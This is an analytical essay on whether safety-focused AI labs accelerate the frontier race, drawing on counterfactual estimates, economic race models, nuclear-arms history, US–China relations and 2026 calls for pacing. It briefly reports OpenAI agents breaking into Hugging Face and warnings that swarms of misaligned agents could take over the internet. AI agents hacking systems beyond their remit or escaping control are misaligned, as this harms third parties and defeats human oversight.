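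The project's central estimate was that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected, with a 90 per cent range of 5 to 17 months. It also guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. These figures are rough because they rest partly on trend lines and partly on one expert's remark.

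### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, but the company was slow to build public products on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January, the New York Times (reprinted in the Deccan Herald) reported a "code red" at Google, which planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said the phrase wasn't his but did not deny that somebody had used it (Fortune, 2023). According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Decoder, Google wanted to add generative AI to every major service with more than a billion users within months.

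ChatGPT's launch is one of the clearest cases of one company's release changing another's schedule. It counts mainly against OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders had left almost two years earlier and Anthropic held back its own chatbot in 2022. The founders' contribution to ChatGPT was GPT-3 and some of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they rate highly.

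Paul Christiano developed RLHF at OpenAI as safety research, with Amodei as his manager. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), he defended the work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so hastened the danger. He thought others would have done it anyway, and that training a model on well-written examples worked nearly as well. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not one of the top ten, and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

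Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as evidence. Microsoft seemed to have trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that Habryka thought it had no commercial future.

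Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than it sounded. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano thought an increase of this size might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and he put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka replied that each new dollar would hasten AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of the new money was aimed at AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

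But Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. He raised his estimate of its impact by 50% when he read that it had reached about 100 million monthly users in two months. A calculation in dollars also leaves out how frightened rivals react.

### Anthropic as a competitor

Anthropic's leaders reportedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*. In 2023, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* complained that OpenAI and Anthropic, "the two ostensibly safety-minded orgs", were speeding up progress by racing each other.

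The charge has become stronger since then, mainly because of AI coding tools. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes and tests software largely by itself. Better coding models matter more to a race than better image generators, because a company's engineers can use them to build its next model while customers help pay for it.

The models also improved quickly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had about a 50% chance of finishing software tasks that take a person about five hours. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the estimate was about twelve hours. These estimates are noisy, but if task length had doubled slightly less than twice a year, the gain would have been much smaller.

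Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose by about 8 points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. But Anthropic's version includes some of its own tests, and Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's public index. That trend steepened in early 2024, before Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, existed, so the tool can't have caused the change.

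Intervals between releases are weaker evidence. Anthropic released Claude 3 eight months after Claude 2, in 2023 and 2024, and Mythos Preview only two months after Opus 4.6, but companies may be releasing smaller improvements more often.

*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a LessWrong post, answers "at least a little". Its author thinks that Amodei's work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably brought powerful AI significantly closer. Anthropic's present effect seems smaller to the author because others are racing too, though as one of two or three real competitors it still puts some pressure on OpenAI to release products with less testing. The author worries more that Anthropic's open pursuit of automated AI research will draw more companies and governments into the race and make it more hostile.

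By late 2025, OpenAI was under pressure from several directions. That December, Altman declared a "Code Red" over Google's Gemini. His memo said OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests (Fortune, 2025). Competition with Google is enough to explain that release, without any pressure from Anthropic.

### What one more competitor does in economic models

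Two economics papers from 2026 model what happens when more companies join the race. They cannot establish what happened in 2020 or 2022, but they clarify what the dispute is about.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

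When there are more than a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI would on average do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

In this model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they can spend the money on safety as well as speed, and the risk falls. Above the critical number of firms, more money makes the race more dangerous.

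Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the reasons to hurry and attaches a size to each. Gan's model covers a "takeoff", which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, so a lab has some reason to wait. It accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the cumulative risk by enough, and Gan calls the cut it demands the hurdle. For *N* competing labs the hurdle is:

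*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, which makes later profits worth less than earlier ones. *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning commercial leadership, and *π* is the winner's share of the industry's future value. With three labs, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, *κ* at 7.5 per cent and *π* at one half, which gives a hurdle of about 8.3 per cent a month.

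Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 comes from harm to others that each lab ignores, because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. If one rule bound all three labs, the contest and the ignored harm would no longer count, and the labs together would accept a month's delay for a risk reduction of only 0.25 per cent.

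| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

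In this model a third lab shortens the takeoff by almost ten months, and a fourth by about three more.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. Gan did not estimate these figures from data on real companies, so the contest's large share of the hurdle follows mostly from the starting assumptions.

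The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the ignored harm closes only 39 per cent, because each cause makes the other worse. The average is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

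More competitors speed up the race both in Gan's model, where every new lab brings its own computing power, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a new firm takes its resources from the others. Gan's result is less general. If each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may devote less of their computing power to capability as more labs join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

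Gan's model also implies, unexpectedly, that if every lab published every finding immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In 2020, OpenAI instead published its method but kept the model itself, so rivals learned how to catch up and still had a reason to race.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders mainly reply that the money would have come anyway. Christiano argued that ChatGPT had such an effect because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so on this view ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by less than four months.

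The reply is harder to assess for Anthropic, which raised $124 million in its first round in 2021 and $81.3 billion in its stock market listing in November 2026. Much of that money might otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google, in which case the field gained less than the full amount. Tallinn wanted his early investment to displace money from careless investors, but an investor who cannot buy into one AI company can put the same money into a rival.

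Defenders can also argue that somebody would have discovered scaling within a year or two. Anthropic says the computing power used for the largest models was already growing tenfold a year when its future founders worked out the scaling laws, which supports this argument. The estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months early is also consistent with it. Critics answer that Google had the design, the chips and the money but did not fully commit until ChatGPT appeared, and that investors in China also held back from very large models until ChatGPT showed there was a market.

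In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting the same people and money among more firms can speed up the race. It is therefore not enough to argue that researchers who change employers add nothing to the total. Anthropic's founders did move from OpenAI, and by late 2025 dozens of top OpenAI researchers had left for Thinking Machines and Meta. But OpenAI also had vacancies to fill after each departure, and some of the replacements probably came from outside the field.

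Christiano accepts that there was some acceleration, but doubts that it did much harm. If developers had held back while computers went on improving, they could later have scaled up much more abruptly. He would rather the first transformative system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because the higher price leaves less room for a sudden jump. He also expects researchers to do most of the useful safety work on systems that are close to being dangerous. Critics reply that early spending uses up spare chips but also encourages manufacturers to build more factories.

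### Weeks, months or years

Christiano estimates a speedup of a few weeks for ChatGPT, while the Rethink Priorities project estimated that GPT-3 arrived almost a year earlier than expected. Some critics think that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

They differ partly because they are estimating different things. A product that appears a year early brings powerful AI a year closer only if everything after it also happens a year earlier. If chip supply limits progress, rivals catch up and most of the gain fades, but if early revenue pays for research that speeds up later research, the gain can last or grow.

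GPT-3 more plausibly sped up the race by months than by years, since DeepMind had already started work on its own large language model and soon overtook GPT-3. A speedup of years is harder to rule out for ChatGPT. Google had already trained comparable models but had not been willing to release one to the public, and there is no trend from which to estimate when it would have become willing.

Internal records could narrow the range. If the computing budgets that Google and DeepMind approved before May 2020 and before November 2022 already included very large language models, the estimates in weeks or months would look right. If the budgets jumped only afterwards, the critics would have a much better case. OpenAI's records may show why it released ChatGPT when it did, and its lawsuit with Musk has already made emails of this kind public. Researchers could test the claim about talent by counting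 how many of Anthropic's staff came from other frontier developers and how many were new to the field.

The most useful figure for now would be how much coding models speed up research at the companies that make them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this a "particularly tractable empirical crux". It says that a speed-up far greater than it estimates would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner, and guesses that a much smaller one would lead some people at Anthropic to expect it later. A company would have to measure how much sooner it finished research that it would have done anyway. Counting tasks would not be enough, because people also use AI for low-value work that they would otherwise have skipped.

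## Whether rivals would have raced anyway

A founder who races because others are racing has to be right that they would keep racing even if she held back or offered them a deal. Governments have built weapons because of similar beliefs about their rivals, and in two famous cases historians can now compare the belief with what the rival was actually doing.

### The race against a German bomb

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first clear evidence that uranium atoms could split. By spring 1939 German officials had organised a group of physicists to study uranium. In August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Joseph Rotblat, whose work helped start the British project, thought the Allies could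 protect themselves against a German bomb only by having their own and threatening to retaliate with it.

These fears were reasonable in 1939, but by mid-1942 they were out of date. The German army had given up control of the research, and in June the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years. Speer agreed to pay for a modest reactor project, but the reactor never worked. Two months later the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

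Allied commanders knew little of this and assumed the worst. They got good evidence only in late November 1944, when an intelligence team called Alsos searched the offices of German physicists in newly captured Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, read the physicists' papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Around the same time, James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, told Rotblat that the Germans had abandoned their effort. Rotblat asked to leave the project and sailed for England on Christmas Eve.

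Rotblat's colleagues carried on. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, the first test took place on 16 July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. By then the project had other purposes, chiefly ending the war with Japan. Rotblat had also heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real point was to subdue the Soviets.

In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled asking other scientists why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on a German rival. The project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it could continue without that fear once it had a staff, a budget and a half-finished product.

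The American bomb also helped start a second race, with the Soviet Union. Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, using designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos. In 1946, while it still had a monopoly, the United States tried to use it to get an agreement putting atomic energy under international control. It meant to keep its own bombs until inspections were working, but Soviet negotiators wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. That failure is a reason to doubt plans to win a race first and negotiate afterwards.

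The comparison with the Manhattan Project is unfair to AI companies in one respect. The German bomb project that the Allies feared was mostly imaginary, whereas OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors release new models every few months. A founder who says that her rivals are racing is not making the Allies' mistake. It is harder to know how those rivals would respond to restraint. The Manhattan Project can't settle that, because the Allies never offered Hitler a joint halt and could not have trusted him to keep one, while the heads of AI companies can talk to one another directly.

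In another respect, the comparison makes the companies' argument look stronger than it is. The Allies feared that an enemy would get the bomb, and building one first gave them some protection. An AI system that escapes human control would threaten its builders too, so building it first protects them much less.

American politicians made a similar error over missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, analysts predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". Spy satellites then showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Satellites later made a limit possible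 by letting each side check that the other was keeping to the arms agreement of 1972.

### Would China pause?

China is the rival that American officials now cite most often. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States could not pause because the Chinese wouldn't. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. One can accept his prediction that China wouldn't pause without accepting his judgement about the stakes.

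Even if China would never pause, the United States could slow down for as long as its lead lasted. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. The gap between released models is only a rough guide to the lead, because companies keep some of their strongest systems to themselves. Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI revealed that it had a more powerful unreleased model.

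A gap of a few months may also take longer than that to close, because Chinese developers learn from American releases and papers and would have less to learn from if the Americans slowed down. If the gap were six months, and Chinese companies could move only half as fast without new American work to follow, they would need a year to catch up. Nobody knows the right fraction, and it has probably risen as Chinese research has improved.

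Chinese developers also need chips. DeepSeek trained the model underneath R1 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of an American-designed chip that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American export rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. This dependence gives the United States some control over its main rival's pace, control it never had over the German or Soviet programme.

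But such control weakens if it persuades China to make its own chips. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators broadly agreed that further American restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. They also thought that Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, which is roughly Bessent's fear.

The size of the American lead over China matters because it limits how long American companies can slow down and still stay ahead. Dario Amodei wrote in September that slowing down might greatly reduce the risk if it delayed critical levels of model capability by "even an extra year or two". If China is less than a year behind, American companies can't slow down that much by themselves and stay ahead, so they would need China to slow down too, or chip controls to hold it back. In November Amodei asked for both in *We Must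 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling on the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Chinese officials may not see why they should slow down for a government that is trying to keep them behind.

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, and in July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming talks as the first of their kind under the Trump administration. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's state visit in late September, the two sides agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Neither the dialogue nor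 the channel limits how fast anyone builds AI. The channel is still useful, because an AI agent that accidentally broke into another country's power grid might look like an act of war. Governments also need some way of talking before they can agree on anything harder.

Bessent's prediction remains untested. China may well refuse to slow down, but no American government has offered it a joint slowdown with inspections and been refused.

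### What the calls for restraint ask

In the summer and autumn of 2026, many of the people running the race asked for a way to slow it, though most of what they signed commits them to very little.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from AI staff, had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later gained more. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools for "deliberately" pacing progress. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for this. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and nobody promised to do so by signing.

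The list of names is still evidence of what people at rival companies want. Besides leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, it includes the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines and senior people at Google. Holden Karnofsky has defended racing partly by arguing that some competitors have no hidden wish to slow down. At least some of their leading scientists evidently do want to, although scientists don't set a company's budget. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

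Jakub Pachocki went further in "An Alien Mind", which OpenAI published on 6 September. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become widely mandated safety bars that developers must clear before continuing. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until then he hoped for voluntary slowdowns. On OpenAI's behalf he promised only to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he gave no threshold for doing so. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier work in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

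*An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also said its research agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

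Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed six days later. He had changed his mind about speed because AI was helping to build its successors and so had been advancing much faster since the summer, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their faults.

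Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would need government help, Amodei wrote, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law, for example, generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

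Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Demis Hassabis backed Amodei more cautiously than Altman and Musk had, and that the White House pushed back. By November Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. In his second essay Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

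The document with the most powerful signatories asks for least on speed. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

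1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. None of the four layers limits how fast a company can train its next model.

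*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". While the executives were at the White House, OpenAI was presenting products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The accord may still help indirectly, because a limit on speed would need outsiders who can see what companies are doing, and the third layer asks companies to let some in.

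### Could self-interest be enough?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that states could agree to a moratorium without trusting or liking each other, because racing is bad for each of them. They say the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race too dangerous. If the first country to build it could overpower everyone else, its rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project, or attack, before it was finished. A hurried project would be more likely to lose control of the system it built. And if the government did keep control, it would have so much power that its own democracy might not survive. On this view, each state would prefer a joint halt to winning, and races only because it fears that the other will cheat.

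Extending Joe Carlsmith's example of two countries gives a rough estimate of how much trust that would take. As before, racing brings a 50 per cent chance of extinction if your side wins, a world that your side shapes is worth 1, and the risk falls to 10 per cent if both sides hold back. Suppose also that a compromise is worth 0.7, a world shaped by the rival is worth nothing to you, and each side is equally likely to win if both race.

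If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.63 to you (0.9 × 0.7) and racing is worth 0.5. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.25 and holding back is worth nothing. Holding back is the better choice only if you are more than about 66 per cent sure that your rival will do the same, which is a lot of confidence to place in an adversary.

Suppose inspections let each side catch the other cheating in time to start racing again, so that a cheat would win only 60 per cent of the time. Cheating would then be worth 0.3, and being cheated would be worth 0.2. A country would now do better to hold back if it thought there was at least a 13 per cent chance that its rival would too. The two countries would trust each other no more than before, but each would have less to lose by holding back.

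Whether rivals would have raced anyway depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. If racing carried only a 5 per cent chance of extinction, racing against a rival that held back would be worth 0.95, and without inspections a compromise worth 0.7 would not be enough to keep a government from racing. Bessent and Amodei may disagree more about the chance of extinction than about China.

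Some politicians have begun to respond to the risks of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that within about two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In October, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), covered the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI.

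Governments can also slow AI for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, and for most of that period few voters were thinking about extinction. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict new data centres. Such opposition may slow all the American developers together, which none of them could arrange alone, but it does not slow China.

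### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

The companies whose leaders endorsed pacing kept releasing stronger models. The LessWrong post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) points to new models that OpenAI and Anthropic both released in September, after Amodei's essay.

On a charitable reading, the companies are caught in the same trap as the labs in the two-lab example. A lab in that position would keep racing while asking for a rule that bound everyone, just as a factory owner might lobby for a pollution law without first installing expensive filters that her competitors lack. Leo Gao of OpenAI made the same point in a comment on the July letter, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

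Critics think the calls for a slower race help keep it going. rahulxyz notes that the heads of these companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction in 2023, and argues that they have since done nothing resembling a slowdown. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked on AGI for decades, calls Amodei's plan "precalculatedly abortive" in his title. Karpf points out that Amodei is asking for a slower race while he is winning it, and asks why the industry should set the pace. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which companies that are behind may see as a proposal to preserve the current ranking.

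Executives can also make the race worse by announcing that nobody will stop. When each lab does best by copying what it expects the other to do, such an announcement makes every lab less likely to stop. Amodei's description of a pause as infeasible has some of this effect, even though he asks for a slower pace in the same essay.

A proposed rule that would bind every company should help distinguish those that want to slow down but fear their rivals from those that only claim to want to slow down, because the first group should welcome it. In an essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, calls for outside auditors to enforce mandatory standards. Yet Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI may have objected to the details, or preferred one federal rule to many state ones.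 Still, when a company lobbies against what its chief scientist's essay supports, the lobbying is better evidence of what the company wants.

More encouragingly, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic does better on the test, because Amodei has asked for a law that would restrict his own company and has let evaluators in without waiting for one to pass. He has also given rivals less reason to suspect a trick than if he had asked them to go first.

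If the companies made conditional promises, nobody would have to guess at their motives. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each announce that they would delay their next large training run by three months if the other two did the same and embedded evaluators confirmed it. A company whose offer was not taken up would have lost nothing, and it would have evidence that its rivals meant to race anyway. Its lawyers would want government approval before it made the offer, so it has reason to ask for that approval.

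## What models and experiments predict a leader will do

If a careful company gets ahead, whether it uses its lead for safety depends on what it gives up by slowing down and on how its rivals respond. In the two-lab example, each lab could only race or work steadily, so a bigger lead could not make anyone more careful. Other models let a leader choose how careful to be, and researchers have recently had people and AI systems play simplified versions of the race.

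### How much safety a lead buys

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

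A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If it chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore the better choice when

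*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e* and no further, or to 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the gap doubles to 0.4, safety doubles to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

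This result supports the lead argument because, for a given set of rivals, a longer lead makes the winner safer. The leader is even safer than the gap alone would allow, since the runner-up also fears a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity toward its rivals, but their derivation uses only the runner-up's enmity. A leader can therefore be careful when its closest rival wouldn't mind losing very much. If the runner-up fears the leader the way OpenAI's founders feared Hassabis, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, however responsible it is.

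Teams could lower their enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model, under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If every team pledges half, and each values a world in which the money goes to those causes at 0.6, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and a gap of 0.2 allows safety of 0.64 instead of 0.4. The promise by Anthropic's founders to give away 80 per cent of their shares could have a similar effect, but only if people at rival companies believed it and liked the causes.

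### What a new team does to the gap

The model takes the gap as given, while critics of the lead argument mostly worry about what shrinks it. If the leader has a capability of 1.0, the runner-up has 0.6 and enmity is still 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8. Now suppose a founder who fears both of them starts a third team and reaches a capability of 0.8. She loses, but she cuts the gap to 0.2 and the leader's safety to 0.4, so the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 60 per cent. If she reaches 1.2 instead, she wins, but the gap is again 0.2 and her own safety is 0.4. She would have to reach 1.4 to make the race as safe as it was before she joined.

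Even if she is more careful than the others, that doesn't help in this model, because a team that insists on more safety than Δ/*e* loses to one that doesn't.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The table applies their formulas with a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
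|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. When everyone's capability is public, this happens because the average gap between the top two teams falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five. But more teams can make the race slightly safer when capability matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. If the maximum capability is 4 instead of 1, the risk is about 5 per cent with two teams and 4 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

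The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But the teams in this model choose their level of safety once and can't react to one another, so they can't use what they know to cooperate.

### A leader that can pause

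*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety benchmark, which stands for the progress of safety research and of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more advanced company is above the benchmark, both companies face a risk of disaster, which generally grows with the gap between that company and the benchmark. The companies care only about profit, and a disaster ends profits for both permanently. Each company's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's rises.

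Under what the economists call the racing profile, both companies always go at full speed. Under the pacing profile, the company that is behind races to catch up. The leader races until it is a chosen distance, possibly zero, above the benchmark, then pauses until the benchmark or its rival catches up. Once both companies are at the benchmark, they advance at its speed and face no risk.

Either profile is an equilibrium if neither company could gain by changing its strategy alone. Whether this holds depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as it actually is. The table uses values from one of the paper's examples (*g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1).

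| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing, with no lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two thresholds | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing only |

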